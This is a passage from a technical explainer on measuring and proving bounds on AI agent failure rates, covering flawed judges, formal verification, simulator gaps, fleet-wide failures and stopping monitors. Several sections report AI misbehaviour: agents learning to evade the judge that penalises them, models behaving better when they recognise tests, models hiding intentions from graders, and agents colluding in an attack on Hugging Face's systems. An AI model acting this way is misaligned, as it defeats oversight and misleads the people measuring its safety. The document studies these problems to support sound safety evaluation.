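| Iterative Unalignment | Single outputs of up to 50 tokens | Estimate |
| ALE | Single short code completions | Estimate, or no answer if its checks fail |
| Weighted Ensemble | Single responses | Unbiased estimate |
| GA-AMLS | One next token | Estimate |
| SCARCE | Conversations of five turns | Estimate, with a limit on overestimation |
| Tree search by Nazeri and colleagues | Single outputs of up to 128 tokens | Guaranteed lower bound |

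These experiments don't include long runs in which an agent uses tools, and none of the six methods gives the upper bound that a threshold test needs. A tester could use the bound that Dietrich and colleagues derived, since the token probabilities give the exact weights. But that bound would not reduce the number of clean runs needed without an assumption about where the failures are.

### When the judge is wrong

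Most of these experiments detect failures the same way for the reference rate as for the estimate, with a method such as a word search, a program that checks code or a classifier's score. The reported errors therefore don't include mistakes in detecting failures. For an agent that rarely fails, those mistakes can be far more common than the failures.

Suppose that the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs. The share of runs it flags is then

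r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs. It would flag about 101 runs in a million if the agent's true failure probability is one in a million, and about 100 if the agent never fails. To tell these agents apart by subtracting the false alarms, the tester would have to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within about half a percent of its true value. Measuring it that precisely takes about 1.5 billion runs already known to be harmless.

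The false alarms would also make a zero-failure test unusable. To pass at a threshold of 10^-5, the agent has to complete about 300,000 runs without a failure, but this judge would flag about 30 of them even if the agent never failed.

The practical solution is for people to check the flagged runs, only about 101 in every million. They would need to be careful, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add about one failure per million runs and double the estimated rate.

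Wang and colleagues correct the estimate with labelled data instead. They multiply the rate of flagged cases by *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and divide by *recall*, the share of real failures that get flagged. For the judge above, precision is 1/101 and recall is 1, so the correction gives the true rate of one in a million.

But precision changes with the agent's failure rate, so a correction measured on one checkpoint can be badly wrong for the next. Suppose further training raises the agent's failure probability tenfold, to 10^-5. The judge now flags about 110 runs in a million, and the old correction gives an estimate of 1.09 × 10^-6, about nine times too low. The tester needs to measure precision again for each checkpoint, for example by checking a sample of its flagged runs.

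Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody rereads the runs that the judge passed. If the judge catches half of the failures, 2,995 runs without a flag show only that the failure probability is at most 0.002. The tester would need about 5,990 unflagged runs to show that it is at most 0.001.

A tester can estimate the share of failures a judge catches by showing it known failures. If the judge catches all 59 of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such failures. The test of the judge and the test of the agent can each be wrong, so the tester has to divide the total allowed probability of error between them. The 59 failures also have to resemble the agent's real ones. Failures are easy to collect from a model altered to fail more often, but they may be more obvious than the original model's failures.

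Training can make this problem worse. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the judge flags a run, the agent learns to avoid the failures the judge catches, so the remaining failures are increasingly ones the judge misses. The share of flagged runs could then fall to almost zero while the true failure probability stays above the threshold. A judge that was not used in training and has been checked against recent failures found by people would give a more reliable count.

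## Bounding the failure probability by proof

A proof can cover every start in a region, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a test of the walking robot covers a few thousand. Even a valid test also has up to a 5% chance of accepting a robot whose failure probability is above the threshold. A proof has no such sampling error, because it doesn't depend on which episodes occurred.

A proof requires a mathematical model of the environment that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Testing requires only a simulator, which the tester can run without knowing its equations. The proven bound holds for the model, and for the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

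### When the states can be listed

If the environment has a limited number of states, *probabilistic model checking* can compute the failure probability directly from a model of the environment, whereas statistical model checking estimates it from samples. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applies the method to policies that choose their actions at random.

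Their program starts from the initial state and uses the policy network to compute the probability of each action. It adds every state that could come next, and repeats this until no new states appear. To get the probability of moving from one state to another, it multiplies the policy's probability of each action by the environment's probability of that move given the action, then sums over the actions. In their example, the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to state B with probability 0.2, so the probability of going up and reaching B is 0.06. A program called Storm then solves the resulting Markov chain.

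The network can be any size because the program uses only its action probabilities, but the number of states limits what can be checked. In one task, where an agent on a grid has to avoid two moving obstacles, the model had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions and took 22 minutes to build and check. The probability of a collision in fewer than 100 steps was 0.84. The number of states equals 25 × 25 × 25, which fits a five-by-five grid with three moving objects. If that is the layout, a third obstacle would multiply the number of states by 25.

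An older shortcut reduces the number of states by following only the policy's most likely action. In a climbing game with falling objects, this cut the model from 40,960 states to 8,192 and the time from 22 minutes to under three. But it gave a collision probability of 0, when the correct probability for the policy was 1. These probabilities have no time limit, so they don't show how soon the player gets hit. Still, a proof about the most likely actions applies to the deployed agent only if the developer makes it always take those actions.

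### MOSAIC: grouping states into boxes

A pendulum's angle and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can list its states. The MOSAIC algorithm by Bacci and Parker works with boxes instead. A box is a range for each variable, such as all angles between 0.1 and 0.2 radians combined with all speeds between 0 and 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Cover the starting states with boxes.
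2. Find out which action the network picks in each box. The program adds a layer to the network whose output is negative if the network picks a given action and positive if it doesn't. It then computes an upper and a lower limit on this output over the whole box. If both are negative, the network picks that action everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, nowhere. Otherwise the program halves the box and tries again.
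3. Compute where each piece of a box can go. Applying the equations of motion to ranges instead of single numbers gives a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat this up to the horizon. If a box contains any failure state, count the whole box as a failure.
5. Compute the highest failure probability for each starting box. Where the pieces of a box lead to different risks, use the worst piece.
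6. Split the starting boxes that have high bounds into smaller ones, and recalculate.

Step 3 accounts for randomness. In the experiments, a hardware fault made each action run twice with probability 0.2. Each piece therefore leads to one box with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2, and the program can apply the usual k-step recursion to boxes instead of states.

Bacci and Parker prove that their bound is never below the true failure probability. This holds because every run of the real system has a matching path through the boxes. The boxes also allow some paths that the real system cannot take, which can only raise the bound.

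The MOSAIC experiments used a pendulum and a cart-pole, a cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. Both policies were networks with three layers of 64 units. The longest reported horizon is seven steps.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| States in the finite model | about 160,000, rising to 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 |
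| Time on a four-core computer | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| Bounds | zero for part of the starting region | close to zero for large parts of the starting region |

A bound of zero means the pendulum can't fail from those starting states within seven steps, even if every action runs twice. Refinement enlarged the region with a bound of zero, so some of the higher bounds in the first calculation came from boxes that were too large.

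Seven time steps is a very short horizon. Bacci and Parker trained the same policies on episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and for the walking robot, seven time steps would last about a tenth of a second.

### Why the bounds loosen

Boxes tend to grow at every step, even when the set of possible states does not. Suppose the possible states form a square, and each step turns the square by 45 degrees without stretching it. After one turn, a box with horizontal and vertical sides must be 1.41 times as wide as the square to contain it. The program then treats every state in this box as possible and turns the whole box at the next step. The box is 11 times as wide as the square after seven steps and 1,024 times as wide after 20. By then it probably contains a failure state, which makes the bound useless.

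Starting with smaller boxes helps, but the number of boxes rises quickly with the number of state variables. To cancel 20 steps of this growth, each starting box must be 1,024 times narrower in every direction. That takes about a million boxes for two variables and about a trillion for four. The humanoid has 348 variables, and just cutting each range in half would give more than 10^104 boxes.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reached a longer horizon, 40 steps of one second, by dividing the state space into fixed cells. Its networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The model assumes that the pilot reacts a second late and, after advice to climb or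 descend, accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

Fixed cells don't grow, but they still loosen the bound, because the calculation assumes the worst advice the network could give within a cell and the worst cell the aircraft could end up in.

The second assumption can badly exaggerate movement. Suppose each cell is 10 feet high, and the other aircraft gets 1 foot closer per second. If it starts in the cell between 100 and 110 feet, it moves to between 99 and 109 feet, which overlaps the cell below. The calculation therefore puts it in the cell between 90 and 100 feet. The same thing happens every second, so after ten seconds the model allows the aircraft to be 100 feet closer, when it has moved only 10.

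Katz and colleagues reduce this error by splitting cells where the choice of next cell makes a large difference to the risk. They first tried this on a simplified problem, in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second:

| Cells | Time | Upper bound on the collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
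| 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

The networks are the same in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from a tighter calculation. A developer could learn nothing about the system's safety from the first row alone.

For the full problem, with four continuous variables plus the previous advice, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It gave an upper bound of 0.0605 on the failure probability over all situations 40 seconds before the aircraft pass. The worst case had both aircraft descending fast. For level flight, the bound was 0.0473. Simulations gave similar but lower figures, so much of the remaining risk probably comes from the pessimistic model of the pilot. The researchers also found, through the calculation, an error in how they had generated the policy.

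### Certificates

The methods so far follow the system through time. A *certificate* avoids this with a function V over states, whose properties have to hold for only one step at a time. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, use certificates for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. Write q for the required probability of doing so. V must never be negative, and it must satisfy three conditions:

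- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − q) in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is below 1/(1 − q) and the agent has not reached the goal, the average value of V after the next step is lower by at least a fixed amount ε, which is greater than zero.

For q = 0.999, V has to be at least 1,000 in the unsafe states.

A version of the three-state robot shows how this works. The robot now walks to a charging dock. At each step, a steady robot reaches the dock with probability 0.1, becomes shaky with probability 0.0005, and otherwise stays steady. A shaky robot falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise becomes steady. This function is a certificate for q = 0.999:

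| State | V | Average V after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Docked (goal) | 0 | – |
| Steady (start) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Shaky | 101 | 100.9 |
| Fallen (unsafe) | 1,000 | – |

For the steady robot, the average is 0.1 × 0 + 0.0005 × 101 + 0.8995 × 1 = 0.95. For the shaky one, it is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9. Each average is at least 0.05 below the corresponding current value, so the third condition holds with ε = 0.05.

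To see why this limits the risk, imagine many robots starting at V = 1, each followed until it docks or its V reaches 1,000. The average of V never rises, so it stays at or below 1. If a fraction r of the robots have reached 1,000, the average is at least 1,000r, because V is never negative for the others. Therefore 1,000r ≤ 1, and r is at most 0.001.

A quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is called a *supermartingale*. The general inequality for one that is never negative is

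Pr(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(start)/λ.

If λ = 1/(1 − q) and V(start) ≤ 1, the failure probability is at most 1 − q. This is Ville's inequality, the same inequality that limited the gambler's chance of reaching $20 by betting on an unacceptable robot.

The proof must also show that the robot reaches the dock. V is never negative, so it can't keep falling by ε on average forever, and the robot eventually either docks or reaches a state where V is 1,000 or more. It therefore docks safely with probability at least 0.999. The true failure probability in this example is about 0.0005, about half the bound of 0.001.

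This guarantee covers every number of steps. A robot that walks forever with a constant hazard can't have such a certificate, because it will eventually fall. For a task like that, we can add the number of steps left to the state. If we also drop the goal and set ε to zero, the k-step failure probability divided by the threshold is a certificate. By the recursion, its average stays the same from one step to the next. Multiplying any other certificate of this kind by the threshold gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and this bound may be easier to check.

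### Training until the proof succeeds

In practice, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. Žikelić and colleagues represent it as a second neural network and train it together with the policy:

1. Train the policy with PPO, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for entering an unsafe state.
2. Train the second network to satisfy the conditions on V at a sample of states.
3. Check with a separate program, the verifier, whether the conditions hold at every state.
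4. If the verifier finds states where they may fail, add these counterexamples to the training data, retrain both networks, and check again on a finer grid.
5. Stop when the verifier finds no more counterexamples, or report "Unknown" when time runs out.

The verifier can check infinitely many states because it knows how fast the functions can change. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a limit on this: if two inputs are a distance d apart, the outputs differ by at most L × d. The verifier lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each relevant grid point, it requires the average of V to fall by more than τK, where

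K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1),

and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the environment and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the drop by at most τK, so V still falls on average there. For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier computes limits on V over whole grid cells.

This loop trains until the failure probability is provably below a chosen value, so it is a stopping rule like the one for the walking robot. Unlike with test-based stopping, the developer doesn't have to divide an error level among the attempts, because an unacceptable policy can't pass by luck on any attempt. The developer can also train on the counterexamples without needing fresh data for the next check, because the verifier covers the whole region every time.

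Žikelić and colleagues ran the loop on three small control tasks with a limit of three hours, using networks with two layers of 128 units. The table gives the highest q for which it found a proof:

| Task | Proven probability of arriving safely | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable linear system | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | 9.6% |

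Failure here includes never reaching the goal. These bounds are 67 to 96 times the walking robot's threshold of 0.001. The true failure probabilities may be much lower, but the proofs don't show that they are.

Low thresholds are probably harder to prove because they need a steeper V. For q = 0.9, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to 10 in the unsafe ones. For q = 0.999, it has to rise to 1,000 over the same distance, which makes its smallest possible Lipschitz constant 111 times larger. With the same average drop, the grid would have to be 111 times finer, so a problem with two variables would need about 12,000 times as many points.

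In another experiment, they started from policies trained with only 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. With these policies fixed, the program found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policies, it proved a success probability of 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds of the loop, and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance after three. It still failed on the pendulum after seven rounds, so the loop seems to need a reasonably good starting policy.

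### A spacecraft without randomness

If the model is deterministic, a certificate can rule out failure completely. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another one. The spacecraft's state is its position and velocity in two dimensions. The speed limit gets lower as the spacecraft approaches the other one, and exceeding it counts as a failure.

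Controllers of seven sizes were trained in the usual way and simulated for 4,000 runs each. All but the smallest docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of runs that kept to the speed limit varied from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to network size.

In this setting, V must fall at every step, not just on average, so it can never rise above its starting level. The unsafe level can therefore be just above the starting level. Mandal and colleagues set the starting level to 1 and the unsafe level to 1.00001. They required V to fall by only 10^-7 per step. This is enough to prove that the craft eventually docks, but V could take up to ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0, so the certificate gives no useful deadline.

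Their loop also retrains the controller and the certificate on counterexamples. They kept both networks small because larger ones take longer to verify. The controller had two layers of 20 units, and the certificate had two layers of 30. They ran five attempts per task, each with a 12-hour limit. With a standard certificate, only one attempt succeeded, on a task where the agent started in a square extending 1 metre from the centre in each direction. Fixing the values of V in the goal and unsafe regions, so that the network didn't have to learn them, increased this distance to 3 metres, but every attempt at 4 metres ran out of time.

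They then split the problem into stages. The first controller brings the craft to the dock from a small region. The next one covers a larger region, but only has to bring the craft to where the first controller's certificate applies. A chain of five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres from the centre in each direction, and took just over 5.7 hours to train and verify.

The time varied a lot between attempts at the same task, so running several in parallel and keeping the first to finish saves time.

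### Repairing a policy after a failed proof

When a proof fails, retraining the policy may fix one problem and cause another elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the parts of the policy that prevent the proof from succeeding. It works on policies that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Like the spacecraft proof, it is meant to rule out failure in the model completely.

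ReachECO follows boxes of possible states forward, as MOSAIC does, until one could lead to an unsafe state. It then searches for a different action that keeps that box safe. There may be none, for example if a car is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. In that case, ReachECO goes back one step and searches for an action there that keeps the agent safe for one step longer. It continues backwards until it finds a repair or reaches the start.

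Repairs for different dangers may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a single set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. ReachECO then checks the changed policy from the earliest step that the repair affects. Under the paper's assumptions, the procedure always ends, either with a proven policy or with "Unknown".

On a cruise-control task with two state variables, it repaired all five trained policies in about 19 seconds each, using full braking as the only new action. It proved the repaired policies safe for an unlimited time, because the set of reachable states stopped growing. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks for another 200,000 steps with a method designed to improve safety, but none was safe in every simulated run.

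Their car-navigation task shows how testing and proof differ. The original policy had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, which puts its failure probability below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The proof still failed because it could not rule out a violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the policy in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, several of which the simulated runs almost never visited. The danger may have been real but too rare to appear in 1,000 runs, or it may have been a false alarm caused by boxes that were too large. Either way, the repaired policy is safe in the model.

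The guarantee depends on the boxes containing every possible next state. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they derived some of these boxes with the help of AI tools and then reviewed them. A mistake in a box could make an invalid proof look valid, so this part of the program needs the most careful checking.

### Policies with memory

Many agents can't see the whole state and have to remember what they saw earlier. A recurrent neural network stores this memory as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Gross and Spieker's method assumes that the action depends only on the current state, so it doesn't apply to recurrent policies. Boxes drawn around the possible hidden states also tend to include many that no real history could produce.

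In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) ask what part of the hidden-state space is reachable and leads to a bad action, given a particular observation. They prove that computing this exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic problem, a task with no known efficient algorithm.

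RNN-ProVe estimates the answer instead. It runs the policy to collect real hidden states, trains a classifier to recognise which hidden states are feasible, and estimates by random sampling how many of those lead to a bad action. The estimate is guaranteed to be within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ. Because this guarantee is partly statistical, a developer who uses it to decide when to stop training has to divide the error level among the checkpoints here too.

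The result is also hard to compare with a failure threshold. It covers a single decision rather than a whole episode, and it measures the volume of the bad hidden states without accounting for how often each state occurs. The error ε is relative to the whole hidden-state space, but the feasible part, which contains the states the agent can actually reach, may be tiny. If the feasible part were 1% of the space, an error of 0.001 would equal a tenth of the feasible part.

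### When the loop does not end

The proofs in these papers cover small systems:

| Work | Largest system with a stated size | Horizon | Proven bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Spieker | 40,960 listed states | Unlimited | Exact value |
| Bacci and Parker | 4 variables | 7 steps | Separate bound for each box |
| Katz and colleagues | 4 variables plus previous advice | 40 steps | 0.0605 |
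| Žikelić and colleagues | 2 variables | Unlimited | 0.067 |
| Mandal and colleagues | 4 variables | Unlimited | 0, in a model without randomness |

The walking humanoid is far beyond these sizes. For a language-model agent, a prover would also need a model of how users and websites respond, which is much harder to write down than the motion of a pendulum.

A training loop that waits for a proof may never finish, so it needs a time limit. If the limit passes without a proof, the policy may be unsafe, or it may be safe but unproven because the certificate network is too small, the grid is too coarse or the boxes are too loose. An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence of a high failure probability.

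Simulating the policy from the counterexample states can help identify the cause. If the policy fails there, the problem is real. If it never fails, a finer grid or smaller boxes may be more useful than further training. The developer can also weaken the requirement, for example by raising the threshold, shortening the horizon or proving the bound for fewer starting states.

A partial proof can shorten a test considerably. Suppose a developer proves that the failure probability is at most 0.0005 from 99% of an agent's usual starts, but cannot prove a bound for the other 1%. The overall failure probability is then at most 0.001 if the agent fails less than about 5% of the time from the remaining starts. A tester can show this with 58 episodes from those starts, if none of them ends in failure. Without the proof, the tester would need 2,995 ordinary episodes with no failures. The importance-sampling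 test that needed only 29 episodes relied on the assumption that the robot never fell from its ordinary starts, and a proof can replace an assumption of that kind.

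## When the tested rate is not the rate in use

Suppose the walking robot completes its 2,995 simulated episodes without a fall, and the developer sends it to work in a warehouse. The test shows with 95% confidence that this policy falls in at most 1 in 1,000 simulated episodes. For the same figure to hold in the warehouse, six things have to be true:

- The robot meets the same mix of starts and tasks as in the test.
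- The simulator behaves like the real robot and the real floor.
- The policy is still the one that passed.
- Episodes are independent of each other.
- The test detected every failure.
- The agent acts the same way in a test as in use.

A proven bound depends on most of these conditions too.

### Starts and tasks that the test left out

Suppose the simulated floor was always dry, but a share s of warehouse episodes take place on a wet one. The test gives no information about wet floors, where the robot might fall every time. The bound on its overall failure probability is therefore

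(1 − s)p* + s.

If one episode in 1,000 is wet, the bound is 0.001999, about twice the threshold. If one in 100 is wet, it is 0.011.

A short test on wet floors lowers the bound a lot. If the test gives an upper bound u on the robot's probability of falling in a wet episode, the last term becomes s × u. With 1% of episodes wet, the developer could run 3,688 dry episodes and 36 wet ones, using half of the 5% error level for each test. If the robot never falls in either test, its failure probability is at most 0.001 on dry floors and 0.1 on wet ones, and the overall bound is 0.00199.

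The bound can also fail when the test included every kind of start but in different proportions from those in use. If no kind of start is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most c times the tested one. For example, a robot might fall in 10% of runs from awkward starts and never from other starts. If 1% of starts are awkward in the test and 5% are in use, its failure probability is 0.001 in the test and 0.005 in use.

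The operator can record the conditions of real episodes to learn how common untested conditions are. Showing that s is at most 0.001 takes 2,995 episodes without an untested condition. It may be easier to forbid the robot from starting in untested conditions.

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for mapping the conditions under which a system is safe. The user supplies a probability distribution over conditions such as sensor error. The method simulates the system under a sample of these conditions, scores how far each run stays from breaking the requirement, and trains a simple model to predict the score. It then calculates a margin of error around the prediction that covers the true score with a chosen probability. If the range of predicted scores in a region, widened by this margin,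 is entirely above zero, the method labels the region safe. If the range includes zero, it splits the region and tries again.

Even if an operator keeps to the safe regions, the system can fail more often than the stated probability. The guarantee is an average over the distribution that the user supplied, and a customer's conditions may cluster in a part of a safe region where failure is more likely.

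### Testing in many buildings

Some conditions, such as the slope of a ramp, stay the same across all episodes at a site. Suppose the robot always falls in 1% of buildings and never in the others. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes in each of three randomly chosen buildings will see no falls 97% of the time, although the average failure probability is ten times the threshold. If the tester instead runs one episode in each of 2,995 randomly chosen buildings, the usual bound is valid for the average over all buildings.

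*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) treats whole environments in this way. Its algorithms train on a limited set of Markov decision processes and give probabilistic guarantees of safety, under several definitions, for new ones from the same distribution.

The number of environments then limits how low a failure rate a developer can show. If the robot works perfectly in 30 random buildings, up to 9.5% of buildings could still be ones where it always falls, however many episodes the developer ran in each. The guarantee also applies only to the population of buildings the developer sampled. A developer who sampled modern warehouses would need new evidence before sending the robot to old hospitals.

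### Real trials to correct a simulator

The earlier limit on how much a training update can change the failure probability also applies to simulator error, but it doesn't help with a walking robot. It would help only if the simulator and the real world produced exactly the same next state at almost every step, and a slightly wrong friction value changes every later position.

Real trials can measure the error directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones by a method called *prediction-powered inference*. They run n cases both in reality and in simulation, and another N cases only in simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate is

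(average simulated score in the N cases) + (average of real score minus simulated score in the n cases).

If the simulated average is 0.80 and real scores average 0.05 lower than simulated ones in the paired cases, the estimate is 0.75. The correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the simulator is poor, as long as both sets of cases come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues mostly use a version that pools all the simulated scores.

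The researchers tested a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm made five real attempts with each object and got partial credit for a successful grasp. With 60 objects tested in reality and 700 more in simulation, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Without the simulator, they would have needed about a third more real trials to get an interval as narrow.

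The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 in that experiment. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the method saved a little over 20% of the real trials. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. Extra simulations narrow the interval only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials.

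At low thresholds, a simulator saves even less. The real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus d, where d is the probability that the robot succeeds in simulation but fails in the matching real episode. After 60 pairs without such a mismatch, d could still be 4.9%, or 49 times the walking robot's threshold. Showing that d is at most 0.1%, the threshold itself, takes 2,995 pairs without a mismatch, and the 2,995 real episodes in those pairs would be enough to test the real robot without a simulator.

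A developer who can't run that many has to assume something about the simulator. One reasonable approach is to run the full test at several levels of friction, motor strength and sensor noise, and accept the robot only if it passes at all of them. The result then depends less on any one setting, but the developer still has to assume that the real values lie within the tested range and that the simulator has no other serious fault.

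### When the policy changes

After an agent is tested, a developer may compress its network to run on a cheaper chip. Someone may also change a language-model agent's standing instructions or give it a new tool. Each change produces an untested agent, just as another training update does. The simplest precaution is to record exactly which weights, settings and instructions passed the test, and to repeat it if any of them change.

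Recorded episodes can sometimes replace a new test. Suppose the operator has a log of 100,000 independent episodes run with the old policy, and both the old and new policies are deterministic. The developer gives the new policy every recorded state. If it always picks the action the old policy took, all of those episodes would have gone the same way under the new policy. The new policy's failure probability is then at most about 0.00003 higher than the old one's, with 95% confidence.

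This works well for an agent that picks from a short list of actions, but not for the walking robot, because compression would slightly alter almost every torque.

An agent that keeps notes between tasks is another difficult case, because the notes affect what it does even if its weights are frozen. The tester should treat the notes as part of the starting state and include agents with months of notes in the test.

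### Copies that fail together

Suppose 1,000 identical robots begin an episode at the same moment, each with a 0.001 probability of falling. If the falls are independent, the chance that ten or more robots fall is about one in ten million. If every fall has a shared cause, such as a faulty clock update, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 robots fall together. The average number of falls is one in both cases, and testing single robots gives the same result.

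Over 1,000 such rounds, which take a little over four hours, the fleet whose falls share a cause has a 63% chance of at least one mass fall. An operator with a few spare robots could cope with the independent falls but not with a mass fall.

A person who finds a prompt that makes one copy of a language-model agent misbehave can send it to every other copy. Agents that communicate can also influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Testing isolated agents one at a time would not measure the risk of a joint attack like this.

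Operators can limit the damage by releasing an agent in stages, updating some copies later than others, and stopping the whole fleet after the first few unexplained failures. They can also set a separate threshold for mass failures. To verify statistically that the fleet meets this threshold, they have to count each run of the whole fleet as one episode, so showing that at most 1 run in 1,000 ends in a mass failure takes 2,995 fleet runs without one.

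### Failures that nobody records

Missed failures make the measured rate lower than the true rate, as with the language-model judges described earlier. Detection often gets worse after release. The simulator reads the robot's torso height at every step, but in the warehouse, staff may have to report falls. If they report only one fall in five, 2,995 episodes without a report show only that the failure probability is at most 0.005. The robot should record its own torso height, and someone should check a random sample of the episodes without reported falls.

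### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested, for instance from an implausible company name or a password in plain view. If it then behaves better than usual, the test underestimates its failure rate.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

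Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those, but fails with probability u in its other tests and in use. The tested rate is then (1 − r)u, so the rate in use is the tested rate divided by 1 − r. A bound of 0.001 on the tested rate becomes a bound of 0.002 on the rate in use if the agent recognises half of its tests, and 0.01 if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no information about u.

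A tester could discard the episodes that the agent recognised as tests and require 2,995 failure-free episodes from the rest. This works only if the tester can tell which episodes the agent recognised, and if the remaining ones are typical of real use. The agent may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The remaining episodes may also be the easier ones, since difficult moral choices are more likely to look staged.

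Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured failure rate. An agent might delete a database because it thinks the task is a game, when it would have left a real one alone. If an agent often recognizes tests, that is a reason to distrust the measured failure rate, but it doesn't by itself show how far off the rate is, or in which direction.

OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines cover this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. They also advise against showing a model's reasoning to automated graders during training, because the model could learn to hide its intentions.

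thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests or internal use revealed such behaviour, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning.

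Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks. The best check is to compare the tested rate with the rate in ordinary use, since ordinary use gives agents fewer signs that they are being tested.

### Updating the bound after release

Ten robots walking eight hours each complete 19,200 episodes a day. If none falls on the first day, the operator can put a new upper bound on the failure probability of about 0.00016, far lower than the bound from the simulated test. Calculating this bound requires no simulator, but it still assumes independent episodes and complete records, and the result applies only to that warehouse and that version of the policy.

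The operator can also use a betting test to find out early that the robot is worse than expected. This time the gambler bets on falls. If the bet is suited to a robot that falls five times as often as the threshold allows, each fall multiplies the gambler's money by 5 and each clean episode by about 0.996. The operator withdraws the robot once an initial $1 has grown to $20.

A robot whose failure probability is at or below the threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering this alarm. If the probability is 0.005, the alarm goes off after about 900 episodes on average, or less than four hours of walking. The robot will have fallen four or five times by then, so this method suits failures that people can tolerate a few times. For an irreversible failure, the operator needs a way to intervene before it happens.

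### Monitors that stop a run

A monitor watches the agent and stops a run that seems likely to fail. If it stops a share c of the runs that would otherwise fail, and stopping is safe, the failure probability drops from p to (1 − c)p. But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that write software, aiming to save money on runs that would end without a correct solution. The monitor consists of small language models (7 to 8 billion parameters) trained on completed runs with known results. It first checks a run after five tool calls, then after every third call. At each check, it computes a failure score from the three most recent actions and their results, and the run ends if the score reaches a threshold.

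Liang and colleagues set the threshold using past successful runs, so that the monitor would have stopped at most 5% of them. They then froze it and applied it to two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro:

| Tasks and agent | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | +0.2% |
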